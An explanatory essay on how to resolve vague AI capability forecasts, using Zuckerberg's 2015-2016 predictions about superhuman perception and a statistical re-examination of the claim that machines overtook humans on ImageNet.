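# How to judge vague AI capability forecasts when benchmarks are saturated but systems are not yet robust

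## What a capability forecast is and what judging one requires

A capability forecast is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a certain thing by a certain date. Its resolution is the decision, by a named judge or under a named rule, on whether it came true. In 2015 and 2016, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), talked about AI that would see and hear better than people within five to ten years. That period is over, but people can still disagree about whether he was right, because image-recognition systems have passed human scores on some standard tests while still failing on pictures that people recognize easily.

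Forecasts about AI go back to the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) searched a database of 257 of them and found 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The experts' dates contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts. It is often harder to work out what a forecast says will happen than to find the date it gives.

### A goal, a possibility and a prediction

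In November 2015 Zuckerberg told the magazine Fast Company that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses". *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (Business Insider India, 2015) reports the quotation and lists the senses he named as vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The last two are not senses, which suggests he was speaking loosely. Five to ten years from then is November 2020 to November 2025.

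At Facebook's developer conference on 12 April 2016, Zuckerberg again described systems "better than people in perception" as a goal, as Fortune (2016) reported. On 27 April, an analyst on the company's earnings call asked what machine learning might bring to users over the next few years. According to Facebook's *Q1 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), Zuckerberg replied that Facebook was focused on services with better perception than people, meaning seeing, hearing and language. He said "I think it's possible" to reach a point in the next five to ten years where computers are "better than people at each of those things". Later in the call, he explained that Facebook's systems could not yet deeply understand what was in a photo or a video, and said that in five or ten years "we'll be able to". Counted from the call, the window ran from April 2021 to April 2026.

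Zuckerberg's answer contained three different claims: a goal, a possibility and a prediction. A goal describes what somebody is trying to do, so if Facebook really was trying, Zuckerberg told the truth even if the company missed the goal. Saying that something is possible within ten years is a weak claim about the world. If the thing happens, the speaker was right, but if it doesn't, the speaker may still have been right, just as a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Only the prediction is proved wrong if the deadline passes and the thing hasn't happened. Zuckerberg predicted that Facebook's systems would understand the content of posts. He described this as "human-level perception", which is a lower standard than beating people.

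The press mostly dropped these distinctions. BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* opened by reporting that machine learning "will match and exceed human capabilities" in vision and speech recognition, and included the sentence containing "possible" only further down. CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* reported that Zuckerberg "expects" the advance and called his remark a prediction.

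The loss can affect a verdict. AGIRecord, an anonymous online tracker of AI predictions and not a strong source, lists the Fast Company goal as a prediction made in 2016 and due in 2026. It marks the prediction incorrect, mainly on the grounds that general cognition remains open. But general cognition was only on the 2015 list. Zuckerberg left it out on the earnings call, and added that better perception "doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better". The entry combines the wider wording of 2015 with the later deadline from 2016, so its verdict is on a statement Zuckerberg never quite made.

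The word "possible" also leaves unclear how likely he thought the advance was, since it fits a ten per cent chance as well as a ninety per cent one. *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015), a proposal for turning commentators' opinions into testable forecasts, describes a panel whose numerical readings of one pundit's vague forecast ranged from 70 to 99 per cent. If the event did not happen, the error would be modest if the pundit had meant 70 per cent and serious if the pundit had meant 99, but readers could not tell from the wording alone which was meant.

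### What makes a forecast resolvable

A forecast that people can later resolve needs a claim, a date, resolution criteria, a judge and a source of evidence. Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which the forecast counts as true or false. The judge is the person, panel or rule that applies them, and the source of evidence is where the judge looks, such as a published table of test results. An example with nearly all of these parts is "By the end of 2030 some publicly available system will name the breed correctly in 95 per cent of the photos in such-and-such a collection, according to the results page of the people who maintain it." The maintainers are the judge, and their results page is the source of evidence.

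Zuckerberg gave a claim and a rough date. "In the next five to 10 years" could set only a deadline, or it could also mean that he expected nothing before the fifth year. Treating the end of the tenth year as the deadline seems fairest. He offered no criteria, judge or source of evidence, and nobody would expect them on an earnings call.

Decision analysts, who help people make choices under uncertainty, have an old check for this kind of looseness. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, call it the clairvoyance test. A quantity passes if a clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. Their example of a failure is the price of wheat in 1980. The clairvoyant knows every wheat price that year but still cannot answer, because the question doesn't specify the quantity, the kind of wheat, the day, the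 exchange, or whether the price is for buying or selling. The clairvoyant could answer if asked for the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago exchange.

Ronald Howard, whose paper *Decision Analysis* (1988) uses the name "clarity test", later described the clairvoyant as someone who knows all events and all measurable quantities, past and future, but has no judgment. This last condition matters for AI forecasts because a clairvoyant without judgment can't decide what "better than people" ought to mean and has to ask before answering.

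Suppose the clairvoyant knows every answer that computers gave about every image up to April 2026, and every answer that people gave or would have given. To judge from this whether computers were by then better than people at seeing, as the 2016 remark puts it, the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether "people" means average adults or radiologists, whether one system has to do everything or a different system may be best at each task, and how many tasks are enough. Facebook had already used similar words about a single task. Social Media Today recounts that on 3 November 2015 the company's engineers described a system that had learned to predict the outcome of what it saw in a video and was right 90 per cent of the time, "better than most humans". If one test of that size were enough, Facebook had reached its goal for vision about two weeks before the Fast Company quotation circulated.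 The quoted words allow that reading, though hardly anyone would accept it.

The remark fails the test, and so do most of the forecasts that people care about. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock 2015) attributes this to a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran a large team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies. He says a rigorous question passes the clairvoyance test but tends to be about something small. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but tournament questions can only cover things like a particular naval clash or a defense budget. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. Margaret Levi, a participant, objected that the small events might not add up to the large one. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that they should shift the odds.

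Tetlock also mentions an easier method, which he credits to Drazen Prelec of MIT, of naming a judge instead of defining criteria. For example, forecasters predict whether an expert panel will say, at the end of 2016, that Russia has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. Nobody has to define "aggressive", because the forecast is about the panel's opinion, which can be checked when the time comes. However, forecasters must guess the panel's standards as well as Russia's behavior.

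If a forecast is already on record and has no panel to judge it, the remaining option is to operationalize it, which means replacing the vague claim with something observable or measurable. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this for AI predictions in general, but they warn that the person who made the prediction may reject the version others extract from it. They also warn that it is easy to cheat by stretching the claim of someone you want to see fail or shrinking the claim of a friend. They recommend choosing the most reasonable testable version before anyone checks whether it is true.

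### The vocabulary of image tests

One invented example can illustrate the standard forms of evidence about machine vision. Suppose a research group collects 10,000 photographs of pet dogs, records the breed of each dog, and counts how many photographs a system labels with the correct breed. The group has made a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with recorded answers and a scoring rule.

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same test items as the system, under specified conditions. On a test of naming dog breeds from photos, fifty passers-by with five seconds per photo might score 60 per cent, while dog-show judges with a reference book and a whole afternoon might score 98.8. A system that scores 90 per cent is "better than humans" by the first baseline and worse by the second. The well-known claim that machines overtook people on ImageNet, a large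 collection of labelled photographs, also depends on which people were tested.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them from each other or from humans. Suppose three systems score 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.1% on the 10,000 dog photographs. Each gap of 0.1 percentage points is ten photographs. Chance in which photographs were collected moves a score near 99% by about as much (the standard error is the square root of 0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000, or roughly 0.1 percentage points), and so would a handful of malamutes mislabeled as huskies. The ranking of the three systems and their lead over the dog-show judges therefore mean very little.

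A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers built and tested a system on and the inputs it now receives. For example, the owners took the 10,000 photographs in daylight, with the dog facing the camera, but a doorbell camera on a wet night might record a grey image of a dog from above, half out of the frame.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or altered to make the system err. To fool an image classifier, somebody might hang a card with the word "cat" around a terrier's neck, or change the color of many pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. They can also do it without altering anything, by going through a thousand ordinary photographs and keeping the twenty that the classifier gets wrong.

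The robustness gap is how far a system that matches people on the standard benchmark falls short of them on inputs like these, or on very simple everyday ones such as counting the dogs in a picture. If the best system names 81 per cent of the doorbell dogs and the dog-show judges name 94 per cent, the gap is 13 points. Measuring the gap requires a human score on the doorbell pictures, because people also do worse in the dark. If a system drops from 99 to 81 per cent and the judges drop to 80, there is no gap.

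### Why more facts may not settle it

Two people who have to resolve the forecast could agree on every number in these invented results and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. One thinks "better than people at seeing" means scoring higher than people on the standard test, and says it came true. The other thinks it means doing at least as well as people wherever people can see, and says it did not. A further study, on dogs in fog, would give neither of them a reason to change their answer, whether it found a gap of 9 points or 15.

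Vague wording does this harm when the evidence is mixed, as it is when a benchmark is saturated but a robustness gap remains. Both judges would have said no if the best system had scored 40 on the standard photographs and worse on the doorbell ones, and yes if it had beaten people on every kind of picture anyone could think of. Armstrong and Sotala would look here for a hidden assumption, a premise that an argument needs but nobody states. In this case, the assumption is that a score on the standard test measures the ability to see in general. The first judge accepts it and the second doesn't, and it is more useful to argue about that than about the score.

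Evidence of what the speaker meant could help. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg illustrated his point with spam filtering, choosing posts for the news feed, and an app that recognizes friends' faces in photos. The faces and the feed suggest that he had in mind the ordinary pictures people upload, which would favor the more lenient judge. Spam filtering would favor the stricter judge, since spammers try to fool the filter. The context therefore narrows the choice only somewhat.

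People need these verdicts to settle bets and to decide which forecasters to trust. Two friends who have bet on whether machines would see better than people must agree on one answer before either pays. Baruch Fischhoff, in an essay from the National Academies, contrasts the foreign-policy experts whom Tetlock studied, who were generally overconfident, with weather forecasters, who see rain on 70 per cent of the days when they give it a 70 per cent chance. Listeners know to discount the experts and trust the weather forecast only because somebody compared explicit forecasts with what happened.

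Governments also act on such statements. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance", meaning about 25 per cent according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, but President Kennedy took the phrase to be more encouraging. Zuckerberg was still making statements about the future of AI in July 2025, when he said that superintelligence was "in sight". Fortune (2025) calls the term "superintelligence" vague and explains it as AI far beyond human ability in virtually every domain. An investor or regulator deciding how much weight to give his statement would do well to check how his earlier ones turned out.

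## Listing what "match human vision" could mean

A judge should write down what a forecast could mean before looking at any results, to avoid the cheating that Armstrong and Sotala warned about. The forecast "AI will match human vision by 2026" leaves open which tasks count, which people set the standard, whether one system has to do every task, how much time and money it may use, whether anyone must have released it, and which statistic compares the machine with the people.

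### The tasks, the people and the machine

Vision consists of many abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists thirteen. Six concern basic features of an image, such as edges, colors, depth and motion. The other seven concern its meaning, and include recognizing objects, counting them, reading, and following what happens in a video. Someone who says "vision" might mean object recognition alone, all thirteen everyday abilities, or those plus specialist work such as reading X-rays.

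"Match human vision" also leaves open which people the system is compared with. In a review of nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that defining AGI as a machine able to do what people can typically do leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scale uses percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". The choice matters a lot for reading X-rays. The median adult in a representative sample has never learned to read one, so almost any working classifier would match that adult, but matching the median radiologist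 is much harder.

How hard it is to be "better than the best human" depends on how many humans took the test. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline, with at least two experts per task. On average, the best of n people picked at random from a group performs better than a fraction n/(n + 1) of that group. That puts the best of two people at the 67th percentile and the best of 99 people at the 99th.

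The same person can read a sign, count the children next to it and judge the gap in the traffic, but computers might need three programs for this. Asking for a single system that does everything is a stricter requirement than it seems. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if a machine's skills grow at different rates, many of them will be far past human level by the time the slowest reaches it. It is also getting harder to distinguish one system from several. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and such a system could pass each picture to a different specialist program. They add that the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

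Matching human vision could also mean matching its cost. Grace, writing for the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts (2014), asks whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level" or whether it has to be as cheap as a human. Grace thinks the expensive version could come years before the cheap one. Speed could be a requirement too, since a car that takes ten seconds to recognize a pedestrian has not matched a human driver.

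On whether the system must be released, AI Impacts reports that respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI experts were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Morris and colleagues agree, because law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use. But outsiders can't easily check what is feasible if nobody has released anything. A judge could compromise by accepting a laboratory system with published results.

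### Five ways to compare the scores

Let x be a picture, y the right answer, and f(x) the machine's answer. A distribution P determines how often each picture appears. The machine's accuracy on P, written A(f, P), is the probability that f(x) = y when x is drawn from P. Similarly, h(x) is the answer given by the comparison group of people, and A(h, P) is their accuracy.

| Reading | Condition | In words |
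|---|---|---|
| Average | A(f, P) ≥ A(h, P) | On one standard collection, the machine is right at least as often as people. |
| Worst-condition | min A(f, Q) ≥ min A(h, Q), each minimum over all Q in a set 𝒬 | The machine's lowest score across several conditions is at least as high as people's lowest. |
| Adversarial | R(f, S) ≥ R(h, S), where R(f, S) = Pr[f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)] and x comes from P | An opponent may replace each picture x with any picture in the allowed set S(x), and the machine holds up at least as well as people. |
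| No-easy-failure | For every task t in a list T: if A(h, t) ≥ a, then A(f, t) ≥ a | The machine fails at nothing that ordinary people can do, with a at 95 per cent, say. |
| Job | E[c(f(x), y)] ≤ E[c(h(x), y)], where x comes from the job and c is the cost of an answer | When the machine replaces a human viewer, its mistakes cost no more on average. |

For "better than people" instead of "match", the average, worst-condition, adversarial and job readings need a strict inequality.

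The set 𝒬 in the worst-condition reading might contain daylight photos, night photos and drawings. A system can't score lower on a mixture of these than on the worst of them alone, because its score on the mixture is a weighted average of its separate scores. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this fact to train classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one experiment, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching the bird to the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 97.3 per cent right on average but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes an index of progress towards AGI, also uses the worst case, scoring each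 family of abilities on its worst set of tests.

The adversarial reading depends on S, the set of alterations an opponent may make to a picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) insist on specifying S first, and they define the risk as the average, over pictures, of the largest loss that an alteration in S can cause. S has to be limited because an opponent free to repaint the whole picture could turn a dog into a cat and fool anybody.

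The job reading can give the opposite result from the average reading. Suppose 1,000 bags go through an airport scanner and ten of them contain knives. The machine misses five knives and stops five harmless bags, so it judges 99.0 per cent of the bags correctly. A human screener misses one knife and stops thirty harmless bags, and so judges 96.9 per cent correctly. If a missed knife costs 1,000 units and a needless search costs one, the machine's mistakes cost 5,005 units and the screener's cost 1,030. A buyer who also counts wages might still choose the worse viewer because it is cheaper overall. AI Impacts raises a similar question about whether AI is "human-level" if it replaces all hairdressers with slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts.

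Few of these readings imply one another. The average reading implies the job reading only in special cases, such as when the job uses the same pictures and every mistake matters equally, and it implies none of the other three. The no-easy-failure reading doesn't imply the average one, since a machine could do everything that people find easy and still do worse than them at telling huskies from malamutes.

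The adversarial reading implies the average reading if the opponent may leave a picture unchanged and none of the allowed alterations lowers people's accuracy. The machine's ordinary accuracy is then at least as high as its accuracy under attack, which is at least as high as people's accuracy under attack. People's accuracy under attack, in turn, equals their ordinary accuracy. If the alterations do lower people's accuracy, the argument fails.

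A machine can satisfy the worst-condition reading and still do much worse than people in some conditions. Suppose people score 95 per cent on drawings and 70 at night, while a machine scores 75 on drawings and 90 at night. The machine passes because its lowest score is 75 and theirs is 70, although it trails them by 20 points on drawings. A stricter condition, A(f, Q) ≥ A(h, Q) for every Q in 𝒬, rules this out. It implies the worst-condition reading, and it also implies the average and no-easy-failure readings if 𝒬 includes the standard collection and the listed tasks.

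Even a modest list of choices gives 300 readings of "match human vision". The choices are three kinds of task (naming objects, everyday seeing, everyday and specialist seeing), three groups of people (median adults, trained adults, the best), one system or several, any cost or human cost, released or merely feasible, and five statistics. Multiplying these gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 360 combinations, but 60 are duplicates because one system for all tasks and a separate system for each are the same when naming objects is the only task.

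### An argument from 2015

People used different readings without saying so in *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, an early 2015 thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The opening post predicted "tremendous advances" in computer vision over the next five to ten years. A commenter replied with a list of "anti-predictions", things that would not happen, including any big commercial success based on dramatic improvements in vision science. The commenter added that companies might do well with vision, but only by avoiding the hard part of the problem, as factories do when they control the lighting, the clutter and the position of the camera.

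Another participant thought machines were already starting to beat humans at many visual tasks, and would have been surprised if any of the anti-predictions came true. A skeptic replied that it was "just not true" that computers were better "at any kind of everyday vision task", and that papers reporting such results typically showed only that an algorithm beat the rate at which human labelers agreed with one another. The optimist cited ImageNet, where the newest system had a slightly lower error rate than a person who had practiced, and forecast that computers would "mop up humans on all vision tasks" within a few years.

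Another commenter compared the kinds of error each side made. Roughly two thirds of the human tester's errors came from not knowing things like dog breeds, not having the test's thousand categories in mind, or having seen too few examples. The machines had trouble with small or thin things, odd angles, shadows, paintings, and partly hidden objects. The commenter thought that most of the machines' problems, but almost none of the skilled human's, were "vision failures in any useful sense".

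The optimist's evidence fits the average reading, but only for one task and against one trained person, while the forecast was about all tasks. To extend the evidence to other tasks, the optimist argued that the algorithms were general, because a program that classifies pictures can also find objects in them and help describe them. That may have been a good reason to expect progress, but it was a premise about the future that the error rates could not establish. The optimist also mentioned that the machine answers in milliseconds while the human had to study reference pictures, which adds speed to the comparison.

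The skeptic restricted the tasks to everyday ones and rejected the usual human baseline. The commenter who compared the errors was closest to the no-easy-failure reading, but also asked whether not knowing dog breeds counts against someone's eyesight, a question about tasks that the list above doesn't address. The same commenter acknowledged that vision might turn out like chess, where computers beat the best humans overall while still doing some fundamental things worse. Accepting that comparison means giving up the no-easy-failure standard and judging by overall results.

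A later commenter in the thread wrote that the prediction about computer vision "doesn't seem to have aged that well", while others were "going fairly well". The commenter gave no argument, and the anti-prediction is harder to refute than that suggests. Someone had asked about driverless cars and was told that they relied on laser range finders, GPS and ready-made maps. A defender could make the same kind of reply about later products. For instance, some phones unlock when they detect their owner's face, but they project infrared dots to measure its shape, which arguably avoids the hard part again. The anti-prediction's main clause looks wrong, but its qualification may protect it from almost any counterexample. Either way, the claim was about sales, so its author could have been wrong about those and still right that machines lagged behind people at everyday seeing.

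### Vague, ambiguous or merely general

These disputes mix three defects, and a judge has to treat each differently. The philosopher Kit Fine separates them in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) using an invented word for numbers, "nice". If the rules are that every number above 15 is nice and every number below 13 is not, the word is vague, because the rules don't cover 13, 14 and 15. If it has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous, and 15 is nice in only one sense. If its single definition is "above 15", it is general, because it covers many numbers, but its meaning is clear.

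The skeptic's sentence in the LessWrong thread is ambiguous. Denying that computers are better than humans at "any" everyday task can mean that they are better at none, or that they are not better at all of them. A single everyday task at which computers are better would refute the first claim but not the second.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can resolve an ambiguous word without departing from its literal meaning but can't do this for a borderline case of a vague word, because none of the word's meanings included a sharp cut-off. The entry quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, on which a statement is vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible situation as allowed or excluded, because the speaker's own habits of language are unsettled. A forecaster from 2016 might have had no answer if asked whether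 a machine matches human vision when it equals people at eleven of the thirteen visual abilities and falls slightly short at counting and depth. Any answer given today would be a new decision, and if money depended on it, the person deciding would probably choose the answer that suited them.

Missing detail often does no harm. The optimist didn't say which company's computers would win, but any company's would do. A missing detail is harmful when the verdict depends on it, as it does on the time allowed per picture. The judge should then add the alternatives to the list of readings.

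### Truth on every admissible reading

After listing the possible readings, the judge needs a rule for combining the answers. Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true for every way of making it completely precise, and that a parallel rule covers ambiguous sentences. Philosophers call this supervaluation. Under this rule, a forecast is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise undetermined.

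The judge has to hold the reading fixed while evaluating a statement. Fine's example is a blob of color on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both undetermined, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the border puts the blob on both sides. Similarly, if Ann bets that machines will match human vision by 2026 and Ben bets that they won't, exactly one of them has won on each reading. "One of them has won" is therefore true, even when "Ann has won" and "Ben has won" are both undetermined.

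The rule can be applied to all 300 readings without checking each one, because most of the choices can be ordered from easy to hard. If a system has been released, it is also feasible. If it works at human cost, it also works when any cost is allowed. If it matches the best people, it also matches the median, assuming that the best do at least as well as the median on every task and condition. If the machine must also meet the standard separately on each task, then each of the five statistics has one easiest reading and one hardest. The easiest requires some laboratory system, at any price, to name objects as well as the median adult. The hardest requires one released system, at human cost, to match the best people at every visual task. Ten checks are then enough. The forecast is false if it fails all five of the easiest readings, true if it passes all five of the hardest, and undetermined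 otherwise.

Philosophers have objected to supervaluation as a theory of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye argues that a sentence isn't true just because it would come out true however one clarified it. At most, it would have been true if somebody had clarified it. A judge can accept this, because Ann deserves her money if she would have won under every clarification that she and Ben could reasonably have agreed on. Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness, but the judging rule doesn't depend on whether his earlier theory is the right account of language.

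A more troubling problem is that whoever decides which readings are admissible can control the verdict. If they admit the hardest readings, hardly any forecast about human-level AI will ever be true, and if they admit a reading on which one small test is enough, hardly any will be false. If they admit both, nearly every forecast is undetermined. Logic limits this choice only a little. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* (2011) requires admissible readings to respect connections of meaning between expressions, which would exclude a reading on which a machine is "better than everyone" but not "better than most people", but all 300 readings meet that requirement.

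Evidence from outside logic, such as what the forecaster said at the time, is a better basis for choosing a reading. The LessWrong optimist wrote "all vision tasks", which rules out a reading that covers only object naming, even though that reading would have helped the optimist later. The skeptic wrote "everyday", which excludes X-rays.

A judge can also consider what listeners understood by showing the original words to people who have not seen the results and asking which readings they would accept. This works less well if the listeners know the forecast only from headlines, as many did with Zuckerberg's remark.

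The third is how the forecast is used. AI Impacts treats human-level performance at human cost as relevant to the labor market, and human-level performance at any cost as more relevant to whether an AI might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. For vision, a company sorting holiday photos can use the average reading, while a regulator of driverless cars needs something closer to the worst-condition reading. The same forecast may deserve a different verdict for each use, in which case the judge should give both and say which use each applies to.

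These considerations can also conflict, and some readings will be doubtful even after the judge has weighed them. Fine saw that "admissible" may itself be vague, and he proposed applying the method again one level up. A judge can do this by working out the verdict both with and without the doubtful reading on the list. If the verdict is the same, the judge doesn't need to decide whether that reading belongs there.

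Context narrows Zuckerberg's 2016 remark to about 20 readings. He complained that Facebook's systems could not yet understand what was in a photo, so naming objects is too little, and nothing he said suggests reading X-rays. He compared computers with "people", which most naturally means ordinary adults, and he was talking about services for a mass audience, which have to be cheap. That leaves one kind of task, one group of people and one level of cost. He didn't specify whether one system must do everything, whether it must have been released, or which of the five statistics applies, so 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 readings remain. Including trained adults, a doubtful case, would make it 40. The main remaining disagreement is over the statistic, because his examples of friends' photos and spam are too mixed to settle it.

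## Checking the claim that machines passed humans on ImageNet

The average reading is the easiest to check because it needs only two scores on one set of pictures. It is also the reading on which researchers first declared that machines had passed humans. In February 2015, nine months before Zuckerberg's first remark, a Microsoft team announced a lower error rate on ImageNet than the published human one. Before relying on that announcement, a judge has to find out who the human was, whether the gap was larger than chance would explain, and how accurate the answer key was.

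### The test and the person behind the human score

The yearly ImageNet competition used photographs from the internet in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to letter openers. There were about 1.2 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a system during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Each picture had one official label. Each system made five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the label.

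To measure how well people do, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed each test picture beside the list of categories, with 13 example photos per category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the team relied on two people who had practiced. The first practiced on 500 pictures, then labeled 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, had an error of 6.8 per cent on the same pictures.

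The second annotator practiced on 100 pictures, labeled 258, and got 12.0 per cent wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8 per cent of the same pictures wrong. People came to cite the first annotator's 5.1 per cent error rate as human performance and mostly forgot the second's. The 2014 paper doesn't name either annotator, but Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labeling page, says on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

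Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. Both were right on 1,352 pictures and both were wrong on 30, so their error rates imply that GoogLeNet alone missed 72 and Karpathy alone missed 46. If they had been equally accurate, each of those 118 pictures would have been a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time.

### Whether 4.94 per cent beats 5.1

Microsoft's system had a top-5 error of 4.94 per cent on all 100,000 test pictures. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported this result in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and got it by combining six neural networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71 per cent on the validation pictures, which would not have beaten Karpathy, so the claim that machines had passed humans depended on counting six networks as one system.

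The claim also depended on treating the human error rate of 5.1 per cent as exact, when it was an estimate from a sample of 1,500 images. Its standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.0 to 6.2 per cent. The machine's standard error is only 0.07 points because it labeled many more images. The gap between the two error rates was 0.16 points, little more than a quarter of the gap's standard error. If the human and the machine were equally accurate, samples of these sizes would show a gap at least this large more than three-quarters of the time.

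On a sample of 1,500 pictures, a gap of 0.16 percentage points is two or three pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues had found about five wrong labels in the sample, which is more than the gap. Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 pictures to establish a lead that small at the usual 95 per cent level, which would take about 1,200 hours at one picture a minute.

The scores from February 2015 were too close to show whether the machine or Karpathy was more accurate. In December of that year the same team reported an error of 3.57 per cent, which is too far below Karpathy's 5.1 for sampling error to explain the difference.

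The choice of person affects the comparison more than the choice of pictures, but the standard error does not account for differences between people. Machines had already matched the second annotator in 2013, when that year's winner had an error of 11.7 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) puts three years between machines matching an untrained person and matching a trained one. Pooling the two annotators' answers raises the human standard instead. They both labeled 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 per cent, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9 per cent. This overstates how well people would do, since a real pair would have to agree on which answers to submit, but it suggests that a small team could have stayed ahead of machines for longer.

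### What each side got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors on the 1,500 pictures by hand. Their main causes were:

| Cause of error | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not thinking of the right category | 18 | none listed |
| Too few examples of the category | 4 | none listed |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
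| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or shadow | 0 | 6 |

The first three rows account for 50 of Karpathy's errors, the two thirds that came up in the LessWrong thread. Without them, his error rate would be 1.7 per cent, while GoogLeNet's would still be 6.3 per cent without its seven errors over breeds and species. One commenter in the thread argued that such errors aren't failures of vision. If that is right, Karpathy was far better than GoogLeNet at vision.

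That subtraction favors Karpathy a bit. He had 13 photos of every breed on the screen, so he probably made some of the 28 errors because he missed a visible difference. Telling similar things apart is part of vision, and the machines were better at it.

He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that people found trivial. Their system got every test picture right in 113 categories, but missed 49 per cent of the letter openers.

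### Better scoring and better-trained people

Allowing five guesses makes some of the test's distinctions meaningless. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so anyone who recognizes a turtle can name all five. Allowing only one guess is unfair because a picture labeled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mouse. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) therefore measured multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess and counts it as correct if it names anything in the picture. Three of the researchers had to check 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures.

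Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, got help with dogs from a competition judge, and had 100 example photos per category instead of Karpathy's 13. Each labeled 2,000 pictures, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from a newer collection made to resemble it. On the ImageNet half, they scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent. The best machine scored 95.5, below three of them. Shankar and colleagues put all five people 3 to 9 points above the machines of early 2015, so the Microsoft claim was false for people as well trained as these.

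The result for 2020 is closer. A paired test between the best person and the best model gave a p-value of 0.037, but the researchers had picked both after seeing the scores, the person from five and the model from 72, so it's fair to call the result a tie. On the 590 object categories, which don't require telling breeds or species apart, the people did better, scoring 97.0 to 99.1 per cent against the best model's 95.0. All five people mislabelled the same ten of the 2,000 pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabelled the same 27, of which 19 showed objects.

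Two years later, machines had caught up on objects as well. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes how a panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google model made on the multi-label pictures. The panel decided that in 298 cases, or 44 per cent, the model was right, the picture was unclear, or the label was bad. About 40 per cent of the 378 real mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, calling dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, while mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another big white dog, was minor.

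The panel then rescored the best person from 2020 on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, along with a newer system called Greedy Soups:

| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

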